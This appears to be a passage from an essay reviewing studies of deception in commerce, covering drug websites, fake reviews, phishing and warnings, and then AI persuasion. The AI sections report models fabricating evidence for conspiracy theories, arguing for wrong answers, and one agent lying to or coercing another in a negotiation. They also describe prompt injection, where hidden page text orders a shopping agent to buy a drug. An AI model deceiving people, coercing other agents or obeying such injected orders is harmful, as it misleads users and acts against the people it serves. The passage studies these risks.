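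The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned an experiment on a situation much like his. In a Federal Register notice (2017), it proposed showing mock drug websites to people who had been in pain for at least three months, and similar sites to doctors. A professional firm would make the sites look like real drug websites.

Boudewyns, Betts and colleagues (2021) tested 366 consumers and 378 primary care physicians in *Experimental evidence of consumer and physician detection and rejection of misleading prescription drug website content*. Each participant saw a website for an invented chronic pain drug, and the website contained no deceptive claims or tactics, a few, or more. The experiments measured whether people accepted the false claims, what they thought of the drug and how interested they were in it, but did not measure purchases.

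Consumers who saw more deceptive content were no more suspicious than those who saw less. To a limited extent, they were also more likely to accept false claims and think well of the drug, so adding lies may have helped the seller a little. Physicians who saw more deceptive content were more likely to find the website deceptive, and those who did tended to believe its claims less and be less interested in the drug. Physicians know roughly what a painkiller can do, so each additional false claim gives them another chance to notice an error.

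Still, FDAnews' *FDA Finds Public Easily Misled by Deceptive Drug Ads* reports that a quarter of the physicians who saw a website with five deceptive claims and tactics said it contained no inaccuracies, as did more than a third of the consumers. The others noticed something, but a reader who catches one false claim may still believe the other four. Half of the physicians who saw explicitly false information found nothing inaccurate, compared with three-quarters of those who saw content that misled only by implication. Even experts are apparently less likely to catch a seller who avoids outright falsehoods, which matters for the misleading truths that the logical definition had trouble with.

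People may also see a warning sign and explain it away. Ivanitskaya and colleagues made two websites for illegitimate pharmacies, with nearly all of the danger signs on the FDA's list for consumers and none of the signs of a safe pharmacy. Between 2005 and 2008, they asked 1,914 undergraduates, most of them in introductory health courses, to suppose that a local pharmacy charged $165 for a month's supply of an invented drug called Beozine. One website offered it for $37.99 and the other for $57.60. The students rated each site from 0 to 10 as a place to buy the drug.

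Half of the students who reviewed the cheaper pharmacy rated it above the midpoint, as did 37% of those who reviewed the other one. When asked why the drug was so cheap, the students who gave these higher ratings suggested low running costs, advertising income, competition or high sales. About a quarter of all the students called the pharmacy they reviewed a very bad place to buy the drug, and they attributed the price to poor quality, a lack of regulation or the sale of customers' data. Students saw the low price as evidence of danger only if they already had some idea of what could be wrong with a cheap medicine.

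This study measured opinions, and none of the students bought anything. It also had no legitimate pharmacy for comparison, so it could not show whether students missed the danger signs or noticed them but did not take them seriously enough. They would have rated an honest website the same if they had missed the signs, and much higher if they had noticed them.

### Choosing the worse product

The best evidence that false information changes what people choose comes from an experiment with fake reviews. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) asked 10,000 people in the United Kingdom to shop on a website that looked like Amazon. Participants picked a product type (headphones, dashboard cameras or cordless vacuum cleaners) and then chose one of five equally priced products. The consumer organisation Which? had tested all five and labelled one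 a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", but participants did not see these labels. Some participants, selected by lottery, received the product they had chosen, which gave participants a reason to choose well.

The control group saw accurate information, namely real star ratings and reviews that agreed with the test results. The other groups saw various kinds of false praise for the worst product. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose the worst and the best product.

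| What the group saw | Chose the worst product | Chose the best product |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reviews | 10.5 | 28.3 |
| Inflated star ratings | 16.3 | 26.7 |
| Inflated ratings and fake written reviews | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Inflated ratings and clumsy fake reviews | 21.5 | 24.0 |
| Inflated ratings, fake written reviews and an endorsement from the site | 24.7 | 24.6 |
| The same, with a warning about fake reviews | 18.9 | 23.9 |

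Inflated ratings and fake written reviews together more than doubled the share of people who chose the worst product, from 10.5% in the control group to 23.1%. Counting all 23.1% as misled would overstate the effect, because about 10 in 100 people would have chosen that product anyway. The fakes therefore account for a little over half of its buyers, assuming they put nobody off.

The inflated ratings gave shoppers false information and also moved the worst product up the list, because the website sorted products by rating. Some people may have chosen it because they saw it earlier. The effect of the fake written reviews is easier to isolate, because both groups with inflated ratings saw the product in its higher position. Adding the fake text raised the product's share by almost another seven percentage points.

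Even the clumsy fake reviews worked. Some praised a face cream, and in others the reviewer admitted that the seller had offered money for a good review. People who saw these were 3.8 percentage points less likely than the control group to say they had read the reviews, so some may have looked only at the stars.

Akesson and colleagues measured choices but did not ask participants what they believed about each product's quality. It is reasonable to infer that false beliefs caused the difference in choices, because the inflated ratings barely influenced people who said they did not trust reviews. But the researchers did not randomly assign distrust, so something else about these people might explain why they were harder to influence.

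To estimate the harm, Akesson and colleagues gave another 1,000 people accurate information about the products and asked what they would pay for each, under rules that made it best to answer truthfully. On average, they valued the best headphones at about £26 and the worst at about £6. By this measure, inflated ratings and fake text together cost each participant about £7, or 12 cents for every dollar spent in a shop like this.

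Unlike in John's case, participants in the experiment had to choose one of the five products. So the experiment shows that false praise can move buyers from one product to another, but not that it can make someone buy who would otherwise have bought nothing. Participants also risked none of their own money. However, 60% said they had spent as much time as they normally would, and the fakes had a slightly larger effect for vacuum cleaners, the most expensive category.

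Akesson and colleagues admit they can't be certain that the suspicious Amazon reviews they adapted were fake. Sincere but mistaken customers might have written some of them. This doesn't affect the result, because readers respond to the text, not to what its author believed. But it means the experiment measures the effect of false information in general, and deception is one source of such information.

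The study is a working paper without peer review, and Which? paid for it. The researchers did the fieldwork in February 2020, but the registry entry, *The impact of fake customer reviews* (Akesson, 2021), dates from October 2021, so it doesn't show that they chose their analysis before seeing the data. This is a minor worry for the main effects, which are large relative to their margins of error. It matters more for comparisons between smaller groups, such as people who trust reviews and people who don't.

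### Learning the truth late or never

Someone who buys bad headphones can hear the problem within a day. A patient who takes an addictive drug may not notice a problem for weeks or months, and by then he may find it hard to stop. Someone who buys a counterfeit medicine and doesn't get better might never suspect the pills, since many illnesses persist even with the right treatment.

This may help explain why experience protects people so little. In the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, fake reviews had a larger effect on people who used Amazon more than once a month. They spent about 30 seconds less on the task and were more likely to rely on ratings and reviews. They may also have had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because a shopper who gets a poor vacuum cleaner knows it is poor but doesn't know that the seller paid for the good reviews.

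Discovering a fraud can change a person's habits. One participant in the study by Dhamija and colleagues had a family member who fell for a fake payment site. Since then, the participant had typed web addresses by hand and compared the pages, and he judged 18 of the 19 sites correctly. This is a single case, but it fits the idea that people learn more from discovering a deception than from long use of the internet.

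Late discovery also makes fraud hard to count. Victims who never find out can't report it, and those who do may be too embarrassed to report it or may think the loss is too small. Official figures based on complaints therefore leave out the most successful deceptions, in which the target still believes the claim. They can also include losses that involved no false belief, such as a payment on a stolen card.

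Early estimates of the harm from phishing depended heavily on the method used. *You've Been Warned* cites one 2007 study that used web server logs to estimate 311,449 victims a year and losses of about $350 million. Another study from the same year estimated that phishing caught about 0.4% of the population annually, which would have been 1.2 million victims among the roughly 300 million people in the United States alone. A consulting firm put the average loss per victim at $257 in 2004 and $1,244 two years later. These figures are about twenty years old and cover only one kind of fraud, so they are no guide to present losses.

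Shoppers who learn that many reviews are fake may also stop believing the honest ones. In the signalling model, this mistrust ruins the market once too many sellers lie. *Misinformation and Mistrust* tries to separate its effect from the direct effect of the false information. The study identified Amazon products whose sellers bought fake reviews, asked shoppers how common they thought such reviews were, and used both in a model of what people buy. In its simulations, fake reviews shift sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and harm consumers, mostly because misinformation leads them to make worse purchases. These results concern a real market, but unlike the randomised comparison by Akesson and colleagues, they depend on the model's assumptions about how shoppers form beliefs.

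### What warnings and training achieve

In the last group of the fake-review experiment, a banner at the top of the page warned that some reviews might be fake and gave advice on spotting them. The banner reduced the share who chose the worst product from 24.7% to 18.9%. The share was 10.5% in the group that saw accurate reviews, so the banner undid about two-fifths of the effect.

Most of the people the warning influenced switched to a middling product, and the share who chose the best one hardly changed. This is to be expected, because a general warning gives shoppers a reason to discount praise but does not tell them which product is good. They became somewhat less likely to choose by star ratings and more likely to choose by brand, which helps only if the familiar brand is better.

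No group saw the banner with accurate reviews, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the banner would harm honest sellers. The harm could be considerable, given how many people distrusted the real laptop shop and the real stockbroker's page. A warning is most useful if it makes people doubt false claims more than true ones. Testing this would require four groups, which would see either accurate or false reviews, with or without the banner.

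Browser warnings often failed in the study by Dhamija and colleagues. When the browser warned that it could not confirm who ran a website, 15 of the 22 participants clicked "OK" without reading the message. Only one could explain afterwards what he had agreed to or refused. Dhamija and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which fraudulent sites obtained information from users 34% of the time, despite toolbars that alerted people to security problems. Such warnings interrupt people who are trying to do something else, and people who see many harmless ones learn to dismiss them.

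Training seems promising because ignorance is a large part of the problem. Seven participants in the phishing study had never heard of phishing, and some users did not know that anyone could copy a website. Grazioli and Wang call their result good news because shoppers can acquire the knowledge they lack, which would not be true of a missing capacity to detect deception. However, they inferred this from the mistakes people made and did not test a training programme. The physicians' results give some support to the idea that training helps, but physicians have years of training in the relevant subject, and a short course on suspicious websites would not teach John whether a particular painkiller is addictive.

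Half-trained people may also pass on their mistakes. A third of the students in the pharmacy study gave other people health information from the internet. These students were significantly worse at judging the two pharmacies than the others, even after Ivanitskaya and colleagues adjusted for age, education and whether the students were studying a health subject.

Regulators can also try to remove false claims before people read them, so that visitors don't have to detect them. In September 2025, the FDA announced that it was sending thousands of letters telling drug companies to take down misleading advertisements, along with about 100 orders to stop deceptive ones. It also began to change a 1997 rule that, in its view, had let companies conceal serious risks in broadcast and digital advertising. Such letters work on companies that have a known address and could lose their licence, but they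 are of little use against a pharmacy that closes its website within a week and opens another. Ivanitskaya and colleagues describe an international police operation in November 2009 in which investigators from 24 countries found 751 websites engaged in illegal activity, such as offering prescription medicines, and had 72 of them taken down.

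## AI systems as deceivers and as deceived users

Unlike a fake review, a chatbot can respond to a reader's doubts as they come up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the language model GPT-4o changed people's political opinions 41% more in a conversation than with a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. If the same holds for sales, companies have a reason to replace the sales text on their websites with a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot tells the truth.

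### Whether false claims persuade better

In the same experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues then used a model with web access to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

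The most persuasive set-ups were usually less accurate. The most persuasive of eight strategies was telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, which persuaded people 27% more than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the researchers combined everything that made models persuasive, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. The averages across all set-ups were 5.6 claims and 16%. The most persuasive models therefore made six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, but also about fifteen accurate claims instead of five. Either increase could explain why they were more persuasive.

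Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims make a model more persuasive by telling Llama 3.1 to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than when it was told to use facts. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two versions differed little in accuracy. Comparing all the set-ups gives somewhat better evidence. Among those with the same total number of claims, the ones with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

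A later series of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI systems against human experts. The experts included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. The AI systems still changed people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters. This advantage seems to come from how much the systems can write. When the researchers limited an AI system to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had extra coaching.

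Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These are correlations, since nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make more false claims.

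The opinion changes mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. This fading would not help John much, because a seller only needs a false belief to last until the customer pays.

If true and false claims persuade about equally well, a persuader with plenty of true things to say gains little by lying. People on both sides of a political issue usually have true things to say. But the claim that an addictive drug causes no dependency is false, so anyone who wants people to believe it has to invent evidence or mislead them with selected truths.

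Conspiracy theories are a better test of such cases, because most have little true evidence to support them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. In one conversation, the model invented evidence that the government controls people's behaviour with chemical trails from aircraft. The participant's confidence rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

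The table shows results for three versions of the model, each tested on a separate sample of about 800 to 1,100 people. Belief is on a scale from 0 to 100, and "false" refers to the model's checkable claims about the theory.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change when arguing for the theory | False claims | Belief change when arguing against it | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
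| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

The instruction to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the model's power to promote conspiracy theories but very little of its power to argue against them. This is good evidence that false claims accounted for some of the model's success in promoting the theories. If the drop had come only from the model arguing less forcefully, its arguments against the theories would presumably have become less persuasive too, but their effect did not shrink significantly.

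Even the accurate version increased belief by 4.6 points, although the researchers' fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false. The remaining false claims may explain part of this increase, and misleading truths may explain the rest. Telling an AI system to say only accurate things therefore does not guarantee that it will persuade honestly.

Costello and colleagues also found that the models had some advantages when arguing for the truth. Belief changed by 40 points or more in 16% of participants when the model argued against a conspiracy theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Conversations against conspiracy theories also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while conversations promoting the theories had little effect on the posts. So the models were better at giving people false beliefs than at getting people to spread them.

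### When a wrong answer costs money

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured choices with money at stake, rather than opinions as in the political experiments. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person who earned money for persuading them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Participants knew only that their partner's help "may or may not be helpful", and they were not allowed to search the web.

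People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy was 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders had smaller effects, with accuracy of 78.0% and 62.4% respectively.

People working alone got only about 30% of the questions wrong, so Claude had fewer answers to correct when it informed people than to spoil when it deceived them. This makes it misleading to compare the changes in accuracy directly, though deception seems to have had the larger effect (15 points, against 12 for informing). Claude in effect corrected about two in five of the wrong answers and spoiled about one in five of the right ones, so by that measure people were easier to persuade of the truth. However, many of the people with wrong answers were probably guessing, and a guess is easier to change than something a person knows.

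Averaged over honest and deceptive advice, people with Claude's help got about 69% right, almost the same as people working alone. We would expect this result if they trusted the advice too much. When a persuader is honest half the time and there are only two answers, its recommendation alone carries no information. A participant who knew this would have judged the arguments and ignored the recommendation. But participants chose the answer Claude recommended in 67.5% of cases.

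Participants did become more careful over the ten questions. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success rate for right answers did not fall significantly. The drop was larger after a participant had stayed very confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. If John knew nothing about the drug, he would have no such warning, because he would have to recognise one of the bot's claims as false before he could learn to distrust the others.

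*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment with 1,192 participants and about 20 observations from each. It reports that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than false verdicts without explanations, and even more than honest explanations did. One possible reason is that a deceiver can choose whatever explanation sounds best, while an honest adviser has to give the real one, which may be complicated or dull.

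These experiments suggest that lying helps most when the truth is of little use to the persuader, as in the bot's case. They don't show that people find falsehoods more persuasive in general.

### One AI agent deceiving another

A program can also be deceived. *Inter-Agent Influence* distinguishes three ways one AI agent can change what another does. In persuasion, the agent offers information, arguments or framings, and the target considers them and comes to prefer the requested action. In deception, the agent changes the target's factual premises by introducing false information. In coercion, the agent threatens or imposes negative consequences, and the target acts to avoid them.

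These definitions treat persuasion and deception as alternatives, whereas Bonnet and colleagues treat deception as a kind of persuasion. In the story of the machine gunners, shooting deserters corresponds to coercion.

In one of the paper's experiments, two AI assistants have to arrange a one-hour meeting between two team leaders whose preferences conflict. There are eight possible slots, and each assistant sees only its own leader's calendar. Each leader has one preferred slot, but the other leader is already booked then. Exactly one slot is acceptable to both, so a fair compromise is always available.

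In the baseline condition, the first assistant had to propose its leader's preferred slot and describe his calendar accurately. In the persuasion condition, it had to insist on the preferred slot without making anything up. In the deception condition, it had the same goal, but its instructions allowed it to make false statements. The second assistant had the same instructions in every condition. Each condition had about 2,000 runs.

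| First assistant's instructions | Gets preferred slot | Gets another acceptable slot | No meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% |
| Deception | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% |

The jump from 2.7% to 36.3% can't be credited to persuasion alone, because only the persuading assistant was told to hold out. The increase also had a drawback, since more than a third of the negotiations failed. Comparing persuasion with deception is more informative because those instructions differed mainly in whether the assistant could lie. Allowing it to lie nearly doubled its success and reduced the number of failed negotiations.

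The benefit of lying depended on the model in the second role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the persuader its preferred slot in only 1% of runs, though it offered a compromise in 94%. It gave a deceiver the slot in 53% of runs. GPT-5.4-mini was easier to persuade, giving up the slot in 62% of runs, and deception raised this to 84%. A model can resist one-sided arguments fairly well and still be easy to deceive.

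This isn't necessarily a flaw in Claude's reasoning. Suppose the first assistant invents a client who can attend only at eleven. If the client existed, moving the other leader's appointment might be sensible. The second assistant can't see the first leader's calendar, so, like John, it may reason correctly from a premise it can't check.

The deception clearly influenced the second assistant's choices, but the experiment did not record what the assistant believed, so any effect on its beliefs has to be inferred from the difference between the two conditions. The graders found a verifiably false assertion in only 67% of the deception runs, so some of the others may have succeeded through pressure or vague suggestions.

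In a coercion condition, the first assistant could file a bad review of the other leader or report the other assistant for misconduct. The first assistant got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, but 44.7% ended without a meeting. These figures aren't comparable with the others because the first assistant was not allowed to compromise and the negotiations were shorter. In the paper's other experiments, AI reviewers approved flawed proposals more often when the proposing agent tried to influence them, and deception had the largest effect.

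### Agents that read web pages for their users

John could ask an AI agent to find and buy a painkiller for him. The agent would read the website in his place, and a dishonest seller would then have two different ways to get the sale.

The seller can write on the product page that the drug causes no dependency. The agent believes this, compares the drug with others and buys it because it seems to suit John best. This fits the definition of deception as successful influence through false information. The agent is still trying to get John what he wants, but it fails because it relies on a false premise.

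The seller can instead hide text in the page that a program reads but a human visitor doesn't see, with an instruction to ignore the agent's task and buy the drug. Computer scientists call this *prompt injection*. If it works, the seller gets the agent to buy the drug by changing its task, without changing its beliefs about the drug. The agent is no longer choosing by its own judgment or John's, so the case is closer to hijacking than to influence.

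One can tell a deceived agent from a hijacked one by giving it reliable evidence that the drug is addictive. A deceived agent should then decline to buy, because its reason for buying is gone, but a hijacked agent should buy anyway, because it is just following the seller's instruction. The table applies this test to four pages, assuming each affects the agent as the seller intends.

| What the page contains | What the agent does after learning that the drug is addictive | What the agent is deceived about |
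|---|---|---|
| A visible claim that the drug causes no dependency | Declines | The drug |
| The same claim in hidden text | Declines | The drug |
| A hidden instruction to buy the drug | Buys | Nothing |
| A hidden message that pretends to be an order from John | Buys, if it thinks John still wants the drug | Who gave the order |

The second row shows that a hidden statement can deceive a program just as a visible one can, so the difference doesn't depend on whether the text is hidden. The last row is a mixed case. The agent has a false belief, but about John's wishes rather than the drug, and it would decline if it learned that the seller had written the message.

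Some agents may follow a seller's hidden instruction because they mistake the seller's words for their user's. Others might follow any sentence phrased as a command, wherever it came from, so a hidden instruction may succeed without causing a false belief about who wrote it. Telling an agent plainly that the seller wrote the text would show which kind it is. If it still obeys, a false belief about the author can't be the explanation.

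Protecting users from hijacked agents and from deceived agents requires different methods. A developer can try to stop hijacking by training an agent never to take orders from web pages. That rule would not protect a shopping agent from a false product description, because the agent has to take information from web pages to be useful. It needs to check that information, for example by comparing sellers' claims with test reports or a medicines regulator's database. An agent can do this faster than a person who judges a shop by its design, but checking won't help if all its sources repeat the same false claim.

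An experiment on deceived shopping agents would therefore need to test false claims and hidden commands on separate pages. If a page contained both, the researchers could not tell which had caused a purchase. The fake-review experiment would be a good model. One group of agents would see accurate product pages, a second would see false praise for the worst product, and a third would see accurate pages with a hidden instruction to buy it. The researchers could also ask each agent to rate the products, to find out whether its beliefs had changed along with its choice. *Inter-Agent Influence* similarly leaves out *jailbreaking*, the use of specially written text to get round a model's safeguards, although it counts this as a form of influence between agents.

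### Whether a model without clear intentions can deceive

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have the belief and the intention that the traditional definition requires. Jones and Bergen (2024) describe both sides in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. Some think models have the right sort of causal connection to the world to have beliefs and intentions about it. Others think models learn only patterns in the form of language and lack the contact with its meaning that beliefs and intentions require.

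Researchers have two main ways to avoid this dispute. The simpler one ignores the mental conditions and counts any false output, or any output that leads to a false belief, as deception. This is easy to apply, but it treats a lie the same as a *hallucination*, a false statement that a model produces without any pressure to mislead. A hallucinating sales bot might wrongly call a safe drug addictive and lose a sale, while a bot that lies to sell will make errors that favour the seller.

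The other way is to define intention by something researchers can observe, as Ward and colleagues do in their causal games. Jones and Bergen propose a test based on incentives. They call deception *strategic* if the system can produce true output when instructions or rewards favour it, but produces deceptive output when they favour deception.

GPT-4o passes this test in the conspiracy experiments. The standard model made false claims 22.8% of the time when arguing for a theory, 4.5% when arguing against one, and 5.9% when arguing for one after being instructed to be accurate. So it could have avoided most of the false claims. Llama 3.1 is less clear, because its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers told it to fabricate. It may have failed to follow the instruction or been unable to tell its true claims from its false ones.

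The test can also classify ordinary errors as strategic. When GPT-4o had to supply more facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%, although nobody had asked it to lie. Its false claims depended on its instructions, but this may be because the task was harder. A person asked for twenty facts in ten minutes will also get more of them wrong than one asked for five. To rule out this explanation, researchers need evidence of how the model treats the same claims when it has no reason to persuade anyone.

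*Inter-Agent Influence* tests for deception more directly, by asking the influencing agent after each conversation whether it had said anything it believed to be false at the time. The paper treats the false claims an agent admits to as a lower bound on deliberate deception, and those it doesn't admit to as an upper bound on hallucination. However, a deceptive agent might also lie when asked. The share of false claims that models acknowledged ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This variation could reflect differences in honesty, memory or how each model understood the question.

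In most of these experiments, a person had told the model to persuade or deceive. If a company tells its bot to say that an addictive drug is safe, we don't need to settle whether the bot has intentions, because the company intends the deception and the bot is its instrument. The case is harder when the company asks only for sales and the bot makes false claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, then used it to choose the best of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn of a conversation. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Selecting for persuasion produced more falsehood although nobody had selected for it, much as when a company keeps whichever of a hundred messages sells the most pills.

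On Krstić's account, such a system deceives if its false claims survived the selection because they misled people. The evidence on accuracy makes this doubtful for political arguments. If true claims would have persuaded just as well, the false ones may have survived only because they added to the number of claims, and their falsity was a side effect. But if a bot sold an addictive drug, its claim that the drug is safe could survive because it misled customers, since the truth about dependency would have put many of them off.
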